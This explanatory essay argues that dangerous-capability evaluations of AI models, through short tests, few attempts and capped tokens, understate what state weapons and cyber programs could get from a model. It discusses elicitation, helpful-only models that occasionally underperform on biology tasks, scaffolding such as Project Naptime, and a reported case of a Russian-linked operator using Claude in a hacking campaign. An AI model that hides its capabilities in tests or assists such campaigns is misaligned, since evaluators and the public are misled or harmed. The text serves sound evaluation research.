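# Why AI evaluators cannot reproduce the resources of state weapons and cyber programs

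## What dangerous-capability tests measure, and what counts as a state program

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how much an AI model could help someone do severe harm, usually with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or through cyberattacks. AI developers run these tests on their own models before release and invite outside organisations and government institutes to run more. The results inform decisions about who may use a model and what safeguards it needs.

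Most dangerous-capability tests are short. The American developer Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. In one of the more elaborate exercises in the model's *System Card* (2026), five biologists with doctorates, working with specialists in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The Soviet Union's biological weapons organisation, Biopreparat, operated from the early 1970s to the early 1990s. Judging whether the model would help a program of that kind requires extrapolating from a 16-hour exercise to about two decades of work.

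An evaluation like Anthropic's is a bounded test, meaning that it has fixed limits on time, money, staff, data and equipment. The test team is the people who run it, whether at a developer, an outside organisation or a government institute. The threat actor is the person, group or state that the test team imagines misusing the model.

### The kinds of test

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts evaluations of weapons and cyber misuse into automated assessments, expert red teaming and human uplift trials.

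In an automated assessment, software gives the model questions or tasks and scores its responses. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, written by virologists with doctorates. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on it, while human experts averaged 0.221. Other assessments give the model a computer and a multi-step task. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how the biosecurity organisation tested OpenAI's model before its limited release in June 2026, using four sets of knowledge questions and three sets of multi-step tasks. The model beat every human specialist on all four question sets. An automated assessment fixes the tasks, tools, number of attempts and scoring. No human attacker takes part, so it cannot measure what a determined person would gain by hiring a colleague or trying again next month.

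In expert red teaming, specialists play the attacker, work with the model on a harmful scenario, and then judge how much it helped. Anthropic had its experts rate Mythos 5.1 from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that only a few people in the world could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0. That spread suggests the result can depend on which experts are chosen, and a red-teaming exercise fixes that choice, along with their hours and the version of the model. There is also no comparison group, so each expert estimates from experience what the same work would look like without the model.

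A human uplift trial compares the results of participants who do a task with the model and others who do the same task without it. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices answered biosecurity questions using either several leading models or ordinary internet search. The novices with models were about four times as accurate. But Carter Musheno, in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, cites a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory that found mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task.

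These trials come closest to answering the question policymakers care about, but they are slow and expensive. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that an automated benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, and that an adequately sized uplift study costs millions. Researchers might repeat such a study once a year, while new models arrive every few months. Each trial also covers only the kind of people it enrols, so an official worried about trained scientists can reasonably object that a trial of novices studied the wrong people.

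Developers do most of the testing themselves, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1. Outside testers include SecureBio; METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own; and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their users. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test for their governments. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outsiders running independent evaluations and reviewing OpenAI's own methods, and subject specialists probing the model directly.

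### Uplift belongs to an actor

Uplift is the difference a model makes to what a given actor can achieve, compared with the same actor without it. Written as a formula:

Uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

P is a probability, and "success" means achieving a stated outcome by a stated date. The model's uplift is the difference between two probabilities for the same threat actor, so it is undefined until that actor is specified.

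Suppose a model raises a lone novice's chance of finishing some harmful project within five years from 0.001 to 0.01, and a state laboratory's chance from 0.90 to 0.95. The novice's uplift is 0.009. The laboratory's is 0.05, more than five times as much, even though the model multiplied the novice's chance by ten and the laboratory's by only about 1.06. A third actor, with good scientists but no way to get the materials, might gain nothing from the same model.

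The date matters too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a later exercise with Mythos 5.2, the successor model. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, and in another scenario 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days. If both judgements are right, the probability of success without the model was close to zero for a team with two working days and quite high for a team with a month. The measured help is large in the first case and small in the second. (There was no control group, so these are opinions about the counterfactual.)

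CSIS compares a harmful outcome to something behind a gate that actors need a ladder to get over. Each actor's money, expertise, materials, staff and authority already form part of the ladder, and AI can add rungs. An explanation of uranium enrichment adds very little for someone without centrifuges or fissile material, but it may help a government that has both.

Developers sometimes name a kind of actor when they report a result. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is more informative than a score alone, but "well-resourced" could mean either a government ministry or a rich private group.

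### Getting a model to show what it can do

A trained model consists of a very large collection of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and retrain the model. Most leading American developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies or take them back.

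Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen data, which changes the model's weights. A scaffold, which does not change the weights, is software around the model that gives it memory and tools, such as web search, so that it can work through a task in many steps.

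Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak. SecureBio typically treats test scores as lower bounds and expects a motivated user with time and resources to get more out of a model than a standard test run does. However, a score will be too high if the test's answers have leaked into the model's training data.

Refusals also make capabilities hard to measure. Developers train their models to turn down dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Testers therefore often use a helpful-only model, a version without that training. On one SecureBio task, the normal version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused outright, while the helpful-only version set a new high score. But Anthropic saw its own helpful-only model occasionally refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

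### What counts as a state program

A state program is a government-run or government-backed effort to build weapons or conduct cyber operations, with its own staff, budget and secrecy. The term covers organisations that have little in common, so it helps to distinguish four cases, the last of which is not a state program. One finer classification, from the research organisation RAND, has five levels, ranging from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber institutions.

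A leading power, such as the United States, Russia or China, already has weapons scientists, laboratories, secret data and intelligence services. For many goals, it is likely to succeed without an AI model, so a model can raise its chance of success only a little. A model could still save it time or help it do something that no country has yet managed.

A moderately resourced state has a government's authority and patience but significant gaps in expertise or equipment. North Korea, a poor country with nuclear weapons, is one example. Zhang recounts that in February 2026, after extensive evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic made the unusual admission that it could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

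State-backed contractors and institutes do a government's work under another name. Biopreparat presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The Chinese company i-Soon, whose internal files leaked in 2024, sold hacking services to government agencies. Such an organization may have a modest staff, commercial deadlines and no access to the state's most valuable secrets. It can also have state money and protection from the police, so its headcount is a poor guide to what it can do.

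A well-funded non-state group has money and perhaps trained people, but no government backing. The best-known case is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Such groups belong in the comparison because developers' descriptions of threat actors often fit them and states equally well. For example, among the safety policies that Zhang surveyed, Anthropic's refers to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and Meta's to "a group with extensive resources".

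### Short of time and access in 2026

Test teams have had fewer resources than even their own methods require. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers said they had days with a new model, where they used to have weeks. They often shared a single access point with other testers and reached its usage caps before they could finish a large evaluation. Stronger models also require harder tests, which use more computing power and in some cases are becoming too expensive to build.

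Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices.

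Some of the access times are public. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects them from developers' and testers' own documents:

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | one week |
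| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most serious risks. The list of test durations is a rough guide because its compiler used an AI model for the research and then made spot checks, and many tests have no published duration. Apollo Research also had early access to Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment of it because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop.

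Outside testing of Mythos 5.1 was similarly limited. METR had access for 10 business days and tested the model's ability to automate AI research rather than its weapons capabilities. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reportedly had no access before release, the first time Anthropic had left it out. Outside testing has largely depended on developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies, and he attributed the short testing windows and limited access to this dependence.

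Some outside evaluations are meant to run longer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for outside evaluators who work inside a developer with the same access as its employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the terms but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by early December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot. That pilot concerns whether models might act against their users, so it would not have been a weapons test even at full length.

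The central argument about states is that a test measures how much a model helps a few people over a short time, while a state program can combine the same model with more experts, secret data, laboratories and years of work. If so, a small benefit in the test does not show that the benefit to a state would also be small.

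## People, laboratories and intelligence support

Two published scales roughly quantify what a threat actor can bring to a project. Zhang proposed one in a master's thesis at Tsinghua University so that test teams could state in advance which attacker they have in mind. RAND published the other in 2024 to help AI companies judge how much security they need against thieves. Both scales distinguish well between small actors but are much coarser for national programs.

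### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang describes a threat actor by six attributes and divides each into four or five tiers:

- technical sophistication, from typing prompts into a chatbot up to changing a model's weights and inventing new methods
- prior domain knowledge, meaning what the actor knows about the relevant weapon, or about hacking, without help from AI
- organizational capacity, from a handful of people who do everything themselves up to an institution of 100 or more
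- operational infrastructure, from consumer equipment up to large facilities such as high-containment laboratories
- financial capacity, from less than $1,000 up to more than $10 million
- time horizon, from less than a day up to more than six months

A complete profile has one grade for each attribute. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, can use a university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and spends several months on the plan. A single label like "moderately capable actor" would not show that this person has knowledge and patience but almost no money or help. Zhang suggests that a test for such an actor should measure how well the model helps with planning and use participants with real expertise, since the researcher already knows the science.

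The scale does not distinguish among programs that reach its highest grade. A biotechnology company with 150 employees, $12 million and a two-year project would get that grade for staff, money and time, and so would the Soviet biological weapons program, which had roughly 200 times as many people.

A developer using Zhang's scale today would give China and a mid-sized defence contractor the same grades for staff, money and time, because the tiers are based largely on terrorism data. The staff tiers come from a study of 254 cases of terrorist organisation. The money tiers rest mainly on forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000, and the time tiers partly on American terrorism cases, 98% of which ended within three years. One of the few expensive cases is Aum Shinrikyo's sarin program, which cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars and puts a religious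 cult in the top money tier with national governments. Zhang calls that tier a preliminary attempt and designed the scale so that others can add more.

None of the six attributes covers intelligence support either. "Infrastructure" means the physical and digital assets an actor can use, so it leaves out spies, intercepted communications and protection from prosecution.

### RAND's five tiers

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the unit is a single cyber operation. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and worked with experts to define five levels of "operational capacity". Each level has a typical size:

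- Amateur attempts: one person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000.
- Professional opportunistic efforts: one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000.
- Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million. (Insiders have far less money and expertise than this, but they have access.)
- Standard operations by leading cyber institutions: 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications.
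- Top-priority operations by the most capable states: 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure that the state has developed over decades.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reused these definitions word for word, so they remain RAND's working scale. The last tier has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of the one before it. Zhang's scale barely distinguishes the two, because 100 people, $10 million and a year already reach or nearly reach its highest grades.

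The dollar figures are budgets for one operation, and RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can mount more than 100 fourth-tier operations every year. The figures also exclude the tools, infrastructure and training that the state has already paid for. A state can reuse a hacking tool once it has built it, so each further operation costs it much less than the same operation would cost a newcomer. A test team that wanted to imitate a single $10 million operation would have to pay for the tools, infrastructure and training as well.

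RAND collects a few national figures on the standing capacity behind these operations. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and another $2.6 billion for training. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million. Former FBI director Christopher Wray implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. The North Korean and Chinese figures deserve less weight than the US budget, which is on record, because they are claims about secretive governments. RAND's experts also agreed much more about the capabilities of small actors than about those of states. Many of the national security specialists among them said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

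### What documented state efforts used

Historical records show roughly how large state weapons programs were, though the records vary greatly in quality. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the Soviet biological weapons program had 25,000 to 32,000 staff at its peak. The best-documented nuclear program is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs.

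Cyber operations are less well documented. In the SolarWinds operation, discovered in December 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software and broke into the networks of several US government departments. The US government identified the hackers as Russian foreign intelligence officers. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

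| Effort | People | Time | Money | How firm the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crop-disease exercise (2026) | 5 biologists, plus specialists in language models | 16 hours | Not published | Firm: the developer's own account |
| Soviet biological weapons program | 25,000–32,000 at its peak | More than six decades, about two of them with Biopreparat | No reliable total | Right order of magnitude, uncertain in detail |
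| Manhattan Project | About 130,000 at its peak | About three years to the first test explosion | About $2 billion at 1940s prices | Firm: official histories |
| SolarWinds operation | At least 1,000 engineers | More than a year | Unknown | Weak: an estimate by Microsoft, one of the victims |
| Stuxnet | Unknown | Several years | Unknown | Very weak: neither government has published an account |

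The staff numbers measure different things. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built or ran its plants, and only a small minority did weapons science. The Soviet figure includes many people who worked on medical defences. According to the Federation of American Scientists, about half of Biopreparat's staff worked on new weapons and about half on cures and antidotes. Even after generous deductions for staff who did other work, thousands of people remain in each case.

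Estimates of the number of sites in the Soviet program also vary. The Federation of American Scientists counts 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress, gives 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, spread across three ministries and Biopreparat, plus a large military testing site. The sources probably differ in what they count as a facility, but secrecy also accounts for part of the gap. Most public knowledge of the program comes from former Biopreparat employees, and the National Defense University notes that even its managers lacked clearance to know about high-level decisions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, outsiders still had no access to the most important facilities two decades after the Soviet collapse.

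The Soviet program was also an exception. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen countries that have organised biological weapons programs since 1900. Most of these programs had fewer than 100 people, and most never had an effective weapon. On Zhang's scale, the typical state biological weapons program would fall below the top tier for staff, while a mid-sized company would be in it. So headcount alone does not identify a state program, and a test team that used Biopreparat as its model of a state would be preparing for a rare case. Large programs are closer to the norm for nuclear weapons, because producing the material takes a lot of industry.

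### Specialists and the dispute over tacit knowledge

A state's most useful employees may be those who have done the work before, because they have tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists and concluded that the need for this knowledge was the main obstacle in both countries' biological programs.

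Ouagrham-Gormley's best-known case is a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. According to *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the plant received detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had designed, but still took five years to produce the weapon. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them, and then needed three more years to adapt the process to their plant.

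In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that leading civilian virologists at Vector, a Soviet virology centre, needed about five years to acquire weapons expertise, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them. American scientists who started without such teachers told her that it took them about two decades. She also cites research from the 1990s that found that turning a civilian physicist into a nuclear weapons physicist takes five to ten years.

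The clearest example comes from outside weapons research. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western laboratories could not match, and some Western scientists suspected them of inventing the results. After the Soviet collapse, a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts that his group greased the thread holding the sample with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. Even after seeing this done, the British group took about a year to get the same results.

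Ouagrham-Gormley locates such knowledge in individuals, in teams and in the habits of organisations. Individuals may not know they have it. A team's knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up, because no member has all of it. On this account, five biologists who meet for a 16-hour exercise bring their personal skills but have no time to develop the shared knowledge of a group that has worked on one problem for years.

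In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the reassurance that people draw from this history. They argue that AI companies' safety assessments wrongly assume that weapons work needs tacit knowledge which a language model cannot supply. In their view, the seemingly tacit skill consists of things that nobody had written down, and a model can give useful guidance in words on each part of a difficult project, such as getting materials, carrying out procedures and fixing problems.

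Brent and McKelvey support this with the case of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a large bomb in 2011 with no scientific training, using information from the internet and a lot of trial and error. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, they hold that his chemistry was easily more complex than the laboratory procedures for working with animal viruses. They also asked three models from 2024 for help with a multi-step virology task and judged the guidance accurate. Their June 2025 preprint, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, adds that it may already be too late for better benchmarks to make a difference.

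Part of the disagreement is over the definition of tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey treat knowledge as tacit only while nobody can easily articulate it, so anything a model can explain no longer counts. Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this reduces tacit knowledge to laboratory tips and leaves out manual skill and the knowledge held by teams and institutions. The factual question is how much of what past programs lacked could have come from a patient adviser who answers questions.

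The Stepnogorsk case leaves open whether a model could replace the help that visiting scientists gave the plant. The scientists could explain why a particular batch had failed, which the plant's written protocols could not do, and a model can also do this to some extent. Nobody knows how much of the scientists' help was explanation and how much was hands-on demonstration. If it was mostly explanation, the case lends some support to Brent and McKelvey, which is not the conclusion its author draws from it.

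Breivik's case is weaker evidence than it first appears. He made explosives, which behave more predictably than living organisms, and he is one success among an unknown number of people who tried something similar and failed. The conversations with models show that the models gave good advice, but not that a person who followed it would succeed. The 153-participant laboratory trial found no significant benefit, which supports Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, at least for inexperienced people using mid-2025 models.

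Models have improved a lot since 2024, and their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test indicate that they have become good at troubleshooting. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, believes language models can already substitute for some knowledge that used to require decades of experience. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, add that expert virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles. Brent and McKelvey are probably right about much of the advice that an experienced colleague would give, and Ouagrham-Gormley about the knowledge that only a working team has.

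The dispute over whether AI models can replace experienced teachers matters less for states than for lone attackers, because states could benefit either way. If models can replace them, a government with good scientists but no weapons veterans could use models to train its staff. If they cannot, a model's advice is most useful to people who can recognise its mistakes and test it under supervision, and governments employ many such people.

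### Laboratories

A laboratory lets a team discover its mistakes. The team at Stepnogorsk spent the three extra years adjusting a process that already worked elsewhere. Small differences in water, equipment or reagents can make a correct protocol fail, and usually the only way to find out which difference matters is to change something and repeat the work. Ouagrham-Gormley says that even experts have to check AI-generated instructions in the laboratory.

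Most tests of AI models leave out feedback from laboratory work. A participant asks the model for a plan, the model writes one and a grader scores it. In a real program, a technician would carry out the first step, report an odd result and ask for another suggestion. A text-only test can therefore overrate a convincing plan with a hidden error that would have ruined the work, or underrate a plan with an error that laboratory staff would have found and corrected within a week.

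Ho and Berg point out that even laboratory trials can mislead. A trial may overstate the danger if it gives participants equipment that a real attacker would struggle to get. It may understate the danger if it is much shorter than a real attempt, or if the participants care less about succeeding. A state with a weapons program already has the equipment, so the first problem largely disappears, but the other two remain. A laboratory trial is therefore more likely to understate the danger from a government than from a terrorist group.

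Laboratories and money do not guarantee success. The American and Soviet biological weapons programs both had contamination problems that they sometimes could not overcome. In the Hear This Idea interview, Ouagrham-Gormley explains that covert programs split people into compartments to avoid detection, which obstructs the exchange of knowledge the work depends on. She thinks that only the United States and the Soviet Union ever succeeded in developing biological weapons, and that even they had limited success. An evaluator who assumed that a state gets the full benefit of its staff and buildings would overestimate what it can do.

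### Intelligence services

Intelligence services can supply details about a target, other people's designs, and goods that nobody will openly sell to the program, none of which scientists or laboratories produce.

A cyber operation against a particular ministry or factory depends on knowing how that organisation works. The people behind Stuxnet needed to know what equipment the Iranian plant used and how its operators had set it up. A model can explain industrial control systems in general, but it has no information about the layout of a secret plant unless someone supplies it. An evaluator who asks a model to attack an invented target has to make up these details or do without them.

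Stolen designs can save years of research. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk on information security, cites China's theft of many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion. In an older case, the metallurgist A. Q. Khan brought centrifuge designs home to Pakistan from his work in the Netherlands in the 1970s, and Pakistan's nuclear program then bought many of the parts abroad through front companies.

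Covert procurement gets a program past export controls, but Ouagrham-Gormley notes that a covert program often has to buy from many suppliers, and the pieces may not fit together or suit the purpose. Its scientists then have to do extra research to make them work, which may reveal further gaps in their knowledge.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a recent case in which a state operator combined intelligence work with a commercial AI model. Anthropic links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group that Microsoft holds responsible for SolarWinds. The operator used Claude at every stage of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, many connected to Ukraine. The operator copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Over several days, the operator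 worked out the product's design, parts and suppliers, as well as details of a product the company had not yet announced.

The model did much of the labour, but people chose the targets and reviewed the results. The stolen material was presumably more useful to a government at war than it would have been to a hobbyist. Standard evaluations do not measure what a model can do with a rival's stolen files, because test teams do not have such files.

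The same publication contains an argument against relying too heavily on headcount. Anthropic says that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individual hackers. In the cases it describes, a lone activist and several criminals ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic sees only activity on its own service and chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such campaigns are. Still, if Anthropic is even partly right, the figure of 1,000 engineers is a worse guide to what a cyber operation needs in 2026 than it was in 2020. Access to secrets and legal protection would then account for more of a state's advantage. The argument applies less to biological and nuclear programs, where much of the work is physical.

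State intelligence can also be poor. Cross and Carus note that the Allies overestimated Germany's biological weapons during the Second World War and seem to have had no idea how large Japan's program was.

### What testers cannot afford and what they may not do

A developer could buy some of the missing resources. It could hire 50 experts instead of five, keep them for a year, rent a laboratory and have them practise on harmless organisms. It could give the model more computing power; Zhang reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that models with larger budgets succeeded more often at cyber tasks. It could also buy the information about unpublished software flaws that a harder cyber benchmark requires. All of this would be expensive for an evaluation company or a university. A leading developer could afford it more easily, since Zhang puts the cost of training a leading model above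 $10 million, the upper limit for an operation in RAND's fourth tier.

Other barriers are legal. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, acquire or stockpile biological weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does the same for chemical weapons. The treaties bind governments, and national laws extend the bans to companies and individuals. Both treaties permit protective research, so a test team can lawfully study detection or medical treatment, but it can't make a weapon to see whether a model helps. The state programs that the team is trying to assess may ignore these bans, as the Soviet Union did when it ran the largest biological weapons program while a party to the biological convention.

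Secrecy law complicates testing what AI models know about nuclear weapons. The US Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons even when a private person works it out without access to government secrets, a doctrine that lawyers call "born secret". Courts have never fully settled how far this doctrine reaches. A test team without security clearances has no authoritative design against which to check a model's answer, and it might not be allowed to share the answer if it were correct.

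The obstacle in cyber tests is getting consent, because American and British law make it a crime to enter someone else's computer system without permission. Many companies let testers attack their networks, but a foreign defence ministry or power grid operator will not. State hackers have the legal cover that RAND includes in its definition of the two highest tiers, and their government has no interest in prosecuting them.

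Even without these laws, a fully realistic test would be a bad idea, because it could create the danger it was meant to measure. If a team tested whether a model could help a group of good scientists build a working biological weapon, and they succeeded, the test would produce the weapon, a written record of how to make it and a group of people who had learned to make it together. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right about shared knowledge, that group would be the most worrying of the three. After the Soviet collapse, Western governments paid to keep weapons scientists at their old institutes so that they would not sell their skills abroad, and she argues that in some cases this preserved the most dangerous teams.

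A larger budget lets a test team do more of what it is already allowed to do, but a security clearance or permission to attack a network has to come from someone with the authority to grant it. Nobody can authorize the development of biological or chemical weapons, because the conventions bind governments too. The more a team spent on making its tests in these areas realistic, the closer it would come to running a weapons program itself, and with Biopreparat's staff, laboratories and freedom of action it would be running one.

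The prohibitions can also serve as an excuse. No treaty limits an exercise to 16 hours or a panel to five people, and no law prevents a year-long study with harmless organisms. Ho and Berg similarly complain that developers omit details from published results, such as the range of possible scores, that would hardly help an attacker. Much of the gap between the first row of the table and the others comes from money and priorities, and developers could narrow it if they wanted to.

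Secrecy limits even tests that would be lawful and affordable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, says that governments and companies keep key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks confidential to prevent misuse. A test team outside government may therefore be able to fund a long, careful study of one step in a weapons program without knowing whether real programs get stuck there.

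## Time, private data and custom training

Staff, laboratories and intelligence services affect what a state program can do with a model's output. The program can also improve the output itself by giving the model more attempts and computing power, building better software around it, or retraining it on data that nobody else has. Test teams do most of this too, but on a smaller scale and without the secret data.

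### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p each time it tries, and the attempts are independent of one another. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. With p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 1% after ten attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000.

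Few test teams make thousands of attempts at every task. For a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran each model five times per task under each set of conditions. If a model has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt (p = 0.001), a team that made five attempts would see only failures 99.5% of the time and might reasonably conclude that the model couldn't do the task. An attacker who ran the same model 1,000 times would probably succeed.

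In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, long runs on hacking tasks cost about $10 each on average, so those 1,000 runs could cost about $10,000, the most that RAND's scale allows a single professional hacker. An attacker can spend that whole budget on one target, but a test team has to cover many tasks because it doesn't know which one an attacker will choose. Making 1,000 attempts at each of the 71 short cyber tasks in the McFadyen study would cost the team about $710,000 per model.

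The formula gives too high a figure when failures are correlated. A model that lacks knowledge it needs for a task will keep failing for the same reason, however many times it tries. If half the tasks in a set are impossible for the model, its success rate can't rise above 50%, even with unlimited attempts.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, found a similar ceiling when they reran an older hacking test on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model scored 0.02 with one attempt, 0.12 with ten and 0.20 with twenty. They expected the score to level off at around 0.50, because every solution the model found was partial and earned half marks.

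The actor must also be able to tell which attempts succeed. In hacking this is often easy, because software can check in seconds whether an attack worked on a copy of the target. A proposed laboratory procedure takes much longer to check. If each check occupied one laboratory for a week, a single laboratory would need about 19 years to check 1,000 attempts, while a program with twenty laboratories could finish within a year.

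Checks can also be wrong. Suppose a quick screening test wrongly passes 1% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, each with a success probability of p = 0.001, the actor should expect about one real success and ten failures that passed the test. A program with experienced staff could investigate all eleven, while a lone attacker might pick the wrong one and give up.

### Longer attempts

A program can also let each attempt run longer. Evaluators measure the length of a run in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, each a little shorter than a word on average. Most tests cap the number of tokens to keep costs down and make models comparable.

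AISI and the security company Irregular raised the token limits on their private hacking tests in late 2025. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million.

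AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. AISI estimated this at about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Its earlier estimates used the smaller budget. AISI acknowledges that the 2.5-million-token cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do, but without the cap the models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a time horizon.

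AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular technical skill from the operator. A state's advantage here comes mainly from money and patience, and a rich criminal group could have much of the same advantage.

The gains vary by subject. McFadyen and colleagues tested models on software, mathematics, medicine and hacking, and found large improvements on several tests. But on a set of medical conversations, every model levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also found diminishing returns and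 eventual plateaus in every period it examined. A biological weapons program would therefore probably gain less from longer runs than a hacking unit would, unless it fed laboratory results back to the model.

### Project Naptime

The best-known example of a scaffold changing a test result dates from 2024. Meta had published a benchmark in which models had to attack small test programs. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on tasks involving buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

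Within months, Glazunov and Brand tested the same model on the same class of tasks with a scaffold they called Project Naptime. The model scored 71% with one attempt and 100% with ten.

Meta's test had given the model a program's source code and required it to answer without reasoning or trying anything out. Naptime let the model look through the code, run small scripts, see how the program responded and check whether a solution worked. Ten attempts with Meta's original prompt reached only 12%, so repeated attempts explain little of the improvement.

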